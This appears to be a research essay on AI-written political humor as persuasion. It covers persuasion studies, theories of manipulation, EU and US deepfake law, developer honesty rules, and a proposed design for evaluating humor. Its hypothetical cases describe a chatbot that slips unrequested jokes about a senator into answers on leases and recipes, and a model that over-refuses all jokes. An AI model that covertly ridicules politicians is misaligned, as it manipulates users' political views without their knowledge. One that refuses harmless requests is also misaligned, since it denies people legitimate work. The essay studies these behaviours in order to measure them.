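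For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic also introduced longer test conversations about elections. It counted failed and borderline responses, so the results describe the model's behavior rather than its effect on voters. Google DeepMind did measure effects on people and reported some of the results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card.

### Is humor only a minor channel?

An evaluator could accept everything above and still decide that humor isn't worth testing. In these experiments, AI persuades mainly by making many claims, which fact-checkers can check. Storytelling and moral appeals, which researchers had good reasons to try, did worse than facts. A model can also fit 37 claims into a conversation much more easily than 37 good jokes.

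The pattern holds for political candidates as well as policy issues. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems argued for leading candidates during campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. The systems changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements did, and they again persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. If facts work best for candidates too, an evaluator with a limited budget should probably check the facts first.

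However, the number of claims explains only part of the difference in persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, it accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that had their developers' own training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those 2.32 points.

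The 2026 experiments contain a similar puzzle, because the AI with limited length and speed made more claims than the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' number by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The debaters may have chosen better claims or expressed them better. Some debaters may have been funny, but these results give no particular reason to think so.

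The objection also assumes that someone will check the claims, and participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at this themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how much people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). This is a good reason to fact-check what AI systems tell people, but it doesn't make humor any more important.

### Nobody has tested humor directly

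The tests that found weak results for storytelling and moral reframing didn't include a humor prompt. Humor is a different technique, so those results don't show how well it would have done.

Older research does not rule out a sizable effect of humor. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's analysis, humor had an average advantage of about 6 points on Hale's scale, which is larger than the 2.26 points by which the information prompt beat the basic prompt. But this comparison is rough, because most humor experiments were much smaller, used different messages and scales, and had widely varying results.

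This reply shows that the objection lacks direct evidence, not that it is wrong. The reply is stronger for attitudes toward people than toward policies, because the three large studies barely measured attitudes toward people. The election experiments narrow that gap, but an AI arguing for a candidate is different from an AI making fun of an opponent.

### Paid participants read what others might skip

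Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from people researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Conversations in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Someone scrolling through her phone might ignore an invitation to discuss housing policy but read a two-line joke about Hale.

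A joke can do more damage overall than a long conversation if it reaches more people, even if it affects each person less. Suppose a campaign tries to reach 1,000 tenants. Twenty agree to a long conversation, which lowers each one's rating of Hale by 10 points, so the average across all 1,000 falls by 0.2 points. If 600 read a joke that lowers each one's rating by 1 point, the average falls by 0.6 points. The joke does more damage as long as it lowers each reader's rating by more than a third of a point.

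However, participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven turns on average, even though they could leave after two and still collect their fee. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A campaign that wants a short message also doesn't need a joke. In the same experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by roughly 7 points, and a campaign could cut such a message down to a factual post.

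The effects of long conversations also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter who sees a joke about Hale every week might remember it better than one long chat, but nobody has compared the two.

This reply is a persuasive criticism of relying on effect sizes from conversations people were paid to have. But showing that humor matters more than facts would also require evidence that ordinary people notice jokes more than short factual posts, and that the jokes change what they think.

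### None of these experiments measured sharing

In the experiments, participants who talked to the model could sign a petition, invest a bonus or donate to charity, but the researchers did not measure whether they shared anything from the conversation with other people. This omission matters for humor because people can forward a joke about Hale in seconds, while few would forward a 14-minute transcript.

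If each reader passes a joke to an average of *s* new readers, who do the same, the total audience is the original audience divided by (1 − *s*), as long as *s* is below 1. At *s* = 0.5 the audience doubles, and at *s* = 0.8 it becomes five times as large. A joke that looks weak in an experiment could therefore have a larger total effect than a stronger message that nobody repeats.

The meme experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that people may well share AI-made humor. Tests of attitudes may also be poor predictors of what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. But information worked well in their own donation experiment, where the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

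Sharing probably adds less persuasion than one would expect from the audience figures, because political jokes often spread among people who already agree with them. People can also repeat a striking fact from a chatbot without forwarding the conversation. The multiplier applies to the joke's effect on each new reader, so a fivefold audience adds no persuasion if that effect is zero.

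## When is persuasion by humor manipulation, and what do the rules say?

An experiment could show that Joke B takes votes from Senator Hale without showing that anyone had done something wrong. A well-argued speech can take votes from him too, and few people would object to it. Critics of persuasive AI mostly object to manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

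*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative AI output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. It is likely both to change or reinforce what people do, believe or prefer and to degrade the independence, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

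Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and point out that someone can play on a person's emotions without giving her a false belief. Joke B could therefore be manipulative even though it makes no claim that a fact-checker could test.

Daniel Susser, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier proposed a narrower definition with other colleagues. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be covert. A father who tells his daughter "after all I've done for you" hides nothing, but he may still be manipulating her.

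Robert Noggle, another philosopher, explains that people commonly consider manipulation wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy. Other moral considerations can outweigh that wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. If Joke B manipulated tenants into voting out a senator who really was a coward, the outcome might be good, but the tenants would still have a complaint about the process.

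Joke B offers no facts or reasons, so it isn't rational persuasion. But it isn't necessarily manipulation, because it may not exploit a bias. Much depends on whether laughing listeners can't object or choose not to, because the comedian has bypassed their judgment only if they can't. The evidence on this is mixed, so nobody can yet classify humor in general as rational persuasion or manipulation.

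A joke also doesn't become manipulative just by arousing emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Contempt may be a fair response to a senator who lets lobbyists write his bills, but not to one who doesn't. So whether Joke B is fair to its audience may depend on Hale's record, which the joke never mentions.

### Four ways to tell a joke about Hale

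A comedian who tells Joke B on stage hides very little. Her audience came for comedy, knows who is talking and can tell that she thinks little of Hale. She isn't manipulating anyone on Susser's account. She might be manipulating them on Klenk's account if she openly relied on a stereotype about Hale's ethnicity to get the laugh. Joke A is more troubling if she knows that Hale's own staff wrote the bill, because the audience can't tell that she made up the lobbyist.

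A user who asks a chatbot for a joke about Hale knows that the joke will be one-sided, so the chatbot has not manipulated him. If he posts it, he is influencing other people, much as if he had bought the joke from a gag writer.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to explain her lease, and the chatbot ends its answer with Joke B. The next week she asks for a soup recipe, and it remarks that the broth has more backbone than Senator Hale. She can see each joke, but she didn't ask for politics and may not notice the pattern. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, and that people are more open to influence from a system they have built rapport with. If the jokes lower her opinion of Hale, this is a much clearer case of manipulation than the comedian's.

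The habit may be unintentional, though, because the model could have picked it up in training without anyone at the company wanting it to. Susser's definition would then not apply, since it requires intention. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on people, so an accidental habit could count.

Finally, a campaign might post a thousand AI-made memes about Hale from two hundred fake accounts. Each meme may obviously be a joke, but the accounts are deceptive because they make it look as if two hundred people independently decided that Hale is ridiculous. A fact-checker who examined only the memes would find nothing false, but an investigator could find out that the people don't exist. If the campaign posted the same memes under its own name, they would be ordinary attack advertising.

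### Why satire deserves protection

A rule broad enough to stop all four would silence the comedian, and satire like hers can do some good. If a lobbyist wrote the housing bill, Joke A spreads a fact Hale would prefer people not to know. It may also reach people who would never read a report on how legislators draft bills.

Research partly supports this defense. Holbert cites a 2007 study that found the political information on *The Daily Show* was as substantive as that on national television news. Studies usually find that satire adds most to the political knowledge of people who aren't very interested in politics. One explanation, the gateway hypothesis, is that comedy leads them to pay more attention to the news afterward.

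However, Holbert considers the gains in knowledge minimal overall. One study of late-night comedy found gains only for easy facts that nearly everyone could pick up. Other studies found that hosts such as David Letterman and Jay Leno joked more about politicians' personalities than about their policies, so their audiences heard more jokes like B than like A. Holbert concludes that the effects are too small to call satire good or bad for democracy. Such small average effects are a weak reason to restrict satire.

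American law protects satire even when it is vicious. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell supposedly recalled having drunken sex with his mother. The court ruled unanimously that a public figure can't win damages for the distress such a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. Hale would lose a similar lawsuit over Joke B because the joke contains no false statement of fact, which is also why it passes a truthfulness evaluation.

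### Is AI humor different?

The comedian is responsible for her jokes. If she is wrong about the lobbyist, she may be booed, told to issue a correction or sued, and clubs may stop booking her. A chatbot has no career to lose, its developer didn't write the joke about the soup, and the tenant didn't ask for it, so it is unclear whom Hale should blame.

He might never hear about it, either. If a chatbot with 50 million users told a joke about him to one user in a thousand, 50,000 people would read it in private conversations, where no rival comedian could reply. El-Sayed and colleagues urge caution partly because so many conversations go without human review. Anthropic similarly warns in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, that a model talking to so many people could affect society far more than one person doing the same thing.

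These objections don't apply equally to all AI humor. People published anonymous satire long before computers, and someone who posts an AI-written joke under his own name is as answerable for it as for one he wrote himself. The fact that an AI wrote a requested joke is therefore a poor reason to treat it differently from a human-written one. Hidden purposes and fake crowds are better reasons for concern, and they would be just as objectionable if people wrote the jokes.

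### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causes them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the wording proposed in 2023, which the final text follows closely.

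A joke that lowers Hale's rating by five points would almost certainly not meet all these conditions. A chatbot built to slip such jokes into tenants' conversations before an election would come closer to meeting them, but a regulator would still have to show that the jokes changed people's decisions and that changing a vote in this way counts as significant harm.

The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, including satirical ones. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, most of the Act's transparency obligations began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add software-detectable marks to AI-made content. These marks don't replace a label that people can see or hear. The duty to label deepfakes applies to those who use AI professionally, not to private individuals posting for fun.

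The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on these rules explain how it interprets the definition of a deepfake. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* lists the criteria, including that the content clearly resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and that its expected audience could mistake it for authentic. A realistic video of Hale listening to the housing bill in his car would probably qualify, but a picture of Joe Biden's head on a cyborg probably would not, because the definition excludes evidently fantastical content.

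Normally the label must be clear when people first see or hear the deepfake. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that makers of evidently satirical or artistic works must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the audience's enjoyment.

The word "evidently" limits this exception. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* infers from the guidelines that any ambiguity rules out the reduced duty for such works. That makes it hard for deadpan satire to qualify. Stephen Colbert's viewers disagreed about whether he meant what he said, so a deepfake in his style might need the full label, and disclosing the deepfake at the start could ruin the joke.

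The deepfake rule covers only images, audio and video, so it doesn't apply to jokes A and B in written form. The Act separately requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign worker who picks the best of a hundred jokes and publishes them under the campaign's name could probably rely on that exemption, even if a regulator thought the jokes informed the public.

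### American deepfake laws and the California rulings

By April 2026, 31 US states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia, reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). In more than half of these states, the law applied to material distributed within a set number of days before an election. Most of the laws exempted material with a disclosure statement, and some states also exempted satire or parody.

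A federal court struck down a California law that required a label even on parody. The dispute began with a 2024 video by Christopher Kohls, a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then banned maliciously distributing deceptive AI-made election content in the months around an election. The law allowed labeled parodies, but in a video the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text.

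Kohls sued. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law while the case continued, noting that a label of the required size would fill Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025, he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment right to free speech. That month he also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. He based that ruling on federal law, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and not on how the companion law treated satire.

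Mendez is a trial judge, so his rulings don't bind judges elsewhere. But other states that require prominent labels on parody can expect the same objection. The European rule partly avoids this objection by letting satirists choose a less intrusive disclosure.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies can regulate written jokes that deepfake laws don't cover. Anthropic's constitution holds its model Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, forbidding even white lies. But these norms "apply to sincere assertions and are not violated by performative assertions." An assertion is performative when both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar exception in his own code of honor.

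So if a user asks Claude for a joke about Hale, Joke B is not a lie. Joke A is less clear, because the constitution also tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through "misleading implicature." If Claude knows that Hale's staff wrote the bill, the exception for performative assertions seems to cover the claim about the audiobook but not the one about the lobbyist.

The honesty rule permits Joke B, so any objection to the joke has to come from a rule on manipulation. That rule probably covers performative assertions. Anthropic lists non-manipulation as a part of honesty, which could suggest that performative assertions are exempt from both rules, but it also asks Claude not to manipulate people in a separate passage. As a test, Anthropic says there that it is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing,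 or that would upset the person if she found out.

The requested joke passes this test easily. The jokes about the lease and the soup would probably fail, since the tenant might well be upset to learn that the chatbot had been trying to influence her opinion of Hale. If a joke counts as an opinion, they would also conflict with Anthropic's instruction that Claude generally not volunteer political opinions.

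A campaign's request for a thousand memes falls under different rules, because the constitution's honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help other people deceive or manipulate someone depends on its principles about avoiding harm, which include a warning against manipulating elections through large-scale disinformation. Claude would have to decide whether memes without false claims count as disinformation, probably without knowing about the fake accounts.

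OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, includes an example in which a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics. OpenAI says the model should provide them and explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth." But the article's readers may have that expectation, and the example doesn't address them, even though under the same rule the model should not mislead third parties.

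OpenAI also permits insults on request. A short, balding computer science professor who asks for a roast should get one. But if a user only complains that a coworker types slowly, the model should not make a sarcastic remark about the coworker. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't insult Hale while explaining a lease.

The October 2025 version has two further rules that matter for political jokes. One forbids the model to steer users toward its own agenda, directly or indirectly. The other forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows political content for a broad audience, even about a specific politician. A worker could therefore get a joke about Hale for voters in general, but not one that uses young renters' money worries to turn them against him. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit mass-producing political messages,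 which would rule out the thousand memes.

Both companies' rules work best when someone has a purpose to hide. Suppose a model jokes about Hale twice as often as about his opponent only because people on the internet did. It might have no agenda and not be trying to influence anyone, so neither OpenAI's rule on agendas nor Anthropic's red-flag test would clearly apply. The tenant would read the same jokes whether or not anyone had planned them. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't require intention, so it could cover this case. But humor isn't on their list of persuasive mechanisms, which they describe as incomplete, or among the cues that Google DeepMind's researchers counted. To enforce a rule based on effects, a developer would have to measure how often its model makes fun of each politician and how those jokes affect users' opinions.

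## How could an evaluation measure persuasion by humor?

An experiment with people can measure how a model's jokes affect readers' opinions of Senator Hale. A much cheaper test of the model alone can show whether it mocks him more readily than his opponent. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods, but combining them to evaluate AI-written humor is still only a proposal.

### Four groups of readers

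Every participant first reads the same short profile of Hale and rates him from 0 to 100. The evaluator then randomly assigns participants to four groups. In a test of Joke A, one group reads the joke and another reads a serious message with the same point: "A lobbyist wrote Senator Hale's housing bill, and all Hale knows about it is what the lobbyist told him." A third group reads a joke about assembling furniture, and the fourth reads nothing more.

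| Groups compared | What a difference in ratings would show |
|---|---|
| Serious message and no message | The point itself changes opinions of Hale |
| Joke about Hale and no message | The joke changes opinions of Hale |
| Unrelated joke and no message | Reading any joke changes how people rate him, perhaps by improving their mood |
| Joke about Hale and unrelated joke | The joke has an effect beyond that of reading any joke |
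| Joke about Hale and serious message | The humor makes the point more or less persuasive |

In an experiment with two comparison groups, Brugman and colleagues matched the length and structure of their articles as closely as they could. They also told people whether an article came from a serious or humorous website, since readers usually know this in real life. An evaluator should do both, and tell every group the same thing about whether an AI wrote the text.

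It is harder to write a serious message that makes the same point as a joke than one of the same length. Before the experiment, other people should read each message, say in their own words what it suggests about Hale, and rate how critical it is. Joke B has several reasonable interpretations, so the evaluator may need a serious version for each interpretation.

These early readers can also say whether the joke is funny. A joke about rent may amuse tenants and bore homeowners, so the evaluator should try it on each audience. Jokes can also lose their effect over time. If a new model's jokes have less effect than an older model's jokes did two years ago, the new jokes may be worse or the audience may have changed. Repeating some of the old jokes in each new round would help distinguish these explanations.

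### What to ask afterward

For both jokes, the main outcome to measure is people's opinion of Hale. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each policy attitude with the same three questions before and after the conversation. An evaluator could do the same with three questions about a politician. A separate question about the housing bill would show whether contempt for Hale also lowers support for his policies.

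An evaluation has to ask different questions about belief for each joke. After Joke A, people could estimate the probability that a lobbyist wrote the bill. Joke B implies nothing so easy to check, but people could predict how Hale would behave, such as whether he would change his vote if a donor complained.

Participants then say how far they think the author was only joking and list the thoughts they had while reading, so that coders can count the objections. These questions should come last because they draw attention to the joke. Brugman and colleagues likewise measured distrust of McDonald's before asking about enjoyment, so that people wouldn't guess the experiment's purpose.

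People who say they would share a joke may not share it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and behavior do not always match, and its experiments recorded actions such as signing a petition. An evaluator could have participants choose one of several messages to pass on to a later participant. This would record a real choice without sending jokes to people who never agreed to take part.

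Some weeks later, the evaluator asks about Hale and the lobbyist again to see whether the effects have faded or grown. This creates an ethical problem, because researchers normally tell participants the truth at the end of the first session. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood it. If the evaluator did this right after the joke, the later answers would reflect the explanation as well as the joke, but if she waited, some people might believe something false for weeks.

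Waiting does less harm if Hale is fictional, because nobody can vote against him. Waiting would be hard to justify for a real senator before an election, especially since fact-checks did not repair the damage that fake videos did to the reputations of Pelosi and Buma. The evaluator should still test jokes about some real politicians, because people who know Hale only from a short profile may change their minds about him unusually easily. In those tests, she could use only jokes whose implied claims are true.

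### Letting people choose what to read

Participants in the four groups read whatever the evaluator gives them, but people online can scroll past a joke. The evaluator could first show everyone several headlines, including one for the joke, one for the serious message and others about sport and cooking, and ask which they would read. People in a fifth group would then read what they chose, while those in the other four would read their assigned messages whatever they chose. Researchers have used similar designs to study partisan news.

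An evaluation can then measure the joke's effect on the people who would choose to read it. Suppose Joke A lowers Hale's rating by 4 points on average when everyone has to read it. Only 30% of people would choose it, and since most of them already dislike Hale, it lowers their ratings by just 1 point. Averaged across the whole public, the effect would be 0.3 points. The 4-point figure would still matter for a joke that a chatbot adds to an answer about a lease, because the tenant doesn't choose to read it.

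### How many people?

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 reflects the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

Having people rate Hale before the message reduces the number of people needed, because the evaluator can then allow for some of them having disliked him from the start. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of *r*, the evaluator needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% as many.

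| Effect (*d*) | Points on Hale's scale | People per group, one rating | People per group, ratings before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

With both ratings, the four groups would need about 2,260 people in total to detect an effect of 2.5 points and 9,040 to detect one of 1.25 points. Existing studies of AI persuasion have been larger. But comparing the joke with the serious message may take more people. If the joke lowers Hale's rating by 4 points and the serious message lowers it by 5, the evaluator needs about 3,500 people in each of those two groups to detect the 1-point difference.

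Asking about Hale beforehand could make people suspicious or reluctant to change their answers. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no significant distortion of this kind. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested for it with 13,163 Americans and found that earlier questions made effects look slightly but consistently smaller. Jordan and colleagues still recommend such questions for most experiments because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. An evaluator could make the purpose less obvious by asking about several politicians, as Brugman and colleagues did when they asked about a list of companies that included McDonald's.

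*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gain shrinks if the design reduces the number of participants. With a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator would have to lose 64% of them before the gain disappeared.

The gain will probably be smaller at the follow-up, since ratings made weeks apart tend to correlate less. If the correlation falls to 0.5, detecting an effect of 2.5 points requires about 1,180 people per group. If 30% of participants don't come back, the evaluator has to start with about 1,680.

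### Why small studies can't settle the matter

Suppose a joke lowers Hale's rating by 2.5 points. A researcher tests it on 50 people, with another 50 as a control group, and collects one rating from each person. She has about an 8% chance of a significant result. The difference would have to be at least 9.8 points to be significant, nearly four times the true effect. About one in eleven significant results would be in the wrong direction, with the joke appearing to raise Hale's rating. If she found no difference, the true effect could still plausibly be nearly 10 points in either direction.

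Averaging many such studies helps only if researchers also publish nonsignificant results. Jordan and colleagues warn that incentives to publish significant findings can fill the literature with misleading evidence from imprecise experiments. A large experiment is informative even when it finds no effect. With 565 people per group and ratings before and after, an estimate of zero would rule out average effects larger than about 1.75 points for the joke tested.

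Brugman and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect equivalent to a *d* of about 0.26 between two groups, based on the average in an earlier meta-analysis of humor. That was sensible, but detecting a *d* of 0.10 takes nearly seven times as many people.

### How many jokes?

A large sample of readers can't make up for a small sample of jokes. Suppose a model's jokes lower Hale's rating by 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between jokes. If the evaluator tests only one joke, this variation gives the estimated average a standard error of 3 points, however many readers take part. Dividing the readers among 30 jokes reduces that error to 3/√30, or about 0.55 points.

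If an evaluator recruits enough readers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one particular joke, she has only about a 13% chance of showing that the model's jokes work in general if she tests one joke. That chance rises to 67% with 30 jokes and 76% with 100. Rao and colleagues allowed for variation among both people and puns by treating them as random samples. An evaluation of humor should therefore use dozens of jokes like A and dozens like B, plus a separate set that people have picked from a larger number, as a campaign would.

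### Can the evaluator save money by using each person twice?

Giving each participant both the joke and the serious message, in random order, would make better use of everyone's time. But the first message may affect how people respond to the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging the results of the two rounds gives the true difference between the messages' effects plus half of any gap between the average carryover effects in the two orders.

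Suppose everyone starts by rating Hale at 50. In the first round, people who read the joke rate him at 46, and people who read the serious message rate him at 45. Then the groups swap messages. Those who now read the joke rate him at 42, because the serious message is still affecting them. Those who now read the serious message rate him at 43. The joke looks one point weaker in the first round and one point stronger in the second, so the average of the two rounds shows no difference.

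Researchers often test for such a gap and combine the rounds if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, this test is less likely to detect a gap than a test of first-round data is to detect an effect of the same size. They still favor using each person twice if researchers can argue that the carryover is equal and report how large a gap would overturn their conclusion.

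That argument is hard to make here, because the serious message states what the joke only implies. A safer way to save money would be to have each person read about several invented politicians, with a joke about one and a serious message about another. Even then, a person who has just read a joke may take the next message less seriously.

### Simulated readers

An evaluator could use language models as readers instead of recruiting people, but in one study the models' judgments matched people's only slightly better than chance. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on a Reddit forum where people say when a reply has changed their mind. The models' agreement scores (κ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, the highest being GPT-5.5's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

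Replies that appealed only to emotion changed people's minds 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. This could be a problem for Joke B, which offers contempt without evidence. The figures are imprecise because only about 60 of the roughly 6,000 replies were of this kind.

A model could fail at the difficult task of predicting one stranger's reaction and still estimate average effects well. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested such estimates using data from 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages across 62 countries. Three language models simulated the participants' answers about as accurately as ordinary regression models did. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were wrong by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the regression models' error. An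 error that large would hide the effect of most jokes about Hale.

When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. Until simulated readers are checked against human reactions to humor, they are at most useful for choosing which jokes to test on people. Even then, the evaluator should include some jokes that the simulated readers rejected, to check whether those rejections were wrong.

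### Testing the model without readers

Kim and colleagues found uneven refusals by swapping the joker and the target in otherwise identical requests. An evaluator can similarly ask for jokes about Hale as a Democrat and as a Republican, with an otherwise identical profile. Real politicians are harder to compare, because one may have had a scandal that the other did not. But a model might treat an invented senator more freely than a real one, so the evaluator should use both.

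Some existing tests come close to measuring persuasion by humor. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, including some for funny stories. The published scores are averages over all kinds of request, so they don't show whether models were less even-handed when joking. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. It didn't include requests for jokes, but its list of manipulation techniques includes presupposition. Its example, "The impact of the failed policy," takes a failure for granted just as Joke A takes the lobbyist for granted.

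A political version for humor could compare three things:

- **Refusals.** Counting only flat refusals would miss much of the unevenness. When asked for jokes by white people about Black people, GPT-4o flatly refused 62.7% of the time. For the reverse, it did so only 25% of the time, and in 47.5% of its responses it offered a different joke instead. Kim and colleagues also counted cases in which a model quietly wrote something gentler than the user wanted.
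- **Harshness.** A model may agree to both requests but call Republican Hale corrupt and Democratic Hale forgetful. Rating the jokes for harshness would reveal this.
- **Implied claims.** The evaluator lists what each joke implies about Hale and checks it against the profile. If 30 of 100 jokes about one version of Hale presuppose bribery and 10 of 100 about the other do, the model is spreading an unsupported accusation unevenly.

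The proposal includes scoring political jokes in this way for harshness and implied claims. The evaluator needs about 680 requests for each version of Hale to detect a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 15%. The requests should vary in wording, because repeating one request 680 times shows only how the model handles that request.

Anthropic's test and the one by Phan and colleagues both use single replies to short prompts. An audit should also include long conversations about other topics, such as leases and recipes, and count the jokes about politicians that the user didn't ask for. This would measure the model's tendency to ridicule politicians.

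### Checking the judge against readers

People can't read every joke in a large audit, so a judge model would do most of the scoring. Kim and colleagues checked their judge on 1,540 responses and found almost perfect agreement with a human expert (κ = 0.93). But the judge only scored whether each response fulfilled the request. People are likely to disagree much more about whether a joke is cruel, and one expert can't represent both Democrats and Republicans.

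As with funniness, agreement between AI judges is not enough to show that they are right. In Anthropic's evaluation, pairs of models agreed on even-handedness 92–94% of the time, while human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed although one sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. Phan and colleagues found that judges differ in how much unevenness they count as bias, though the judges ranked the tested models in the same order.

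The evaluator should therefore recruit equal numbers of readers from the left, center and right, and compare the judge with each group separately. Suppose Democrats rate a joke's harshness at 4 out of 5 when Hale is a Democrat and 3 when he is a Republican, while Republicans give the reverse ratings. If 70% of the readers are Democrats, the averages are 3.7 and 3.3, and a judge that shared the Democrats' bias would seem to agree with the public. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, both averages are 3.5, and the judge's bias is easier to see.

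An even simpler check is to give the judge the same joke twice, changing only Hale's party. The harshness score should stay the same. The evaluator could also remove any mention of the party before the judge sees the joke, but this won't work if the punchline depends on knowing it.

Readers should say in their own words what each joke suggests. The evaluator can then check whether the judge's list of implied claims includes the common answers. When readers split between several interpretations, as they may with Joke B, the judge should report the split instead of choosing one interpretation.

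### A model that refuses every joke would pass

If an evaluator scored all humor as a risk, a model could get a perfect score by never being funny. It would refuse jokes about everyone equally and never lower anyone's opinion of Hale, but it would be useless to comedians and to tenants who want to laugh at a powerful man. Kim and colleagues regard blocking harmless jokes as a harm in itself because it keeps people from using a legitimate creative tool. Half of their 80 requests were explicitly benign, which makes this kind of overcaution measurable.

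Phan and colleagues guard against a similar problem by scoring balance and helpfulness separately. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, which an evaluation of balance alone would have missed.

An evaluation of humor should likewise report how many harmless requests a model fulfills, how funny people find the results, and any effect on opinions of Hale. It should count unrequested ridicule and uneven treatment separately, since a model that writes an effective joke on request has done what the user wanted. It should also check any change in belief against the facts, because a joke that loses Hale votes may have taught readers something true.
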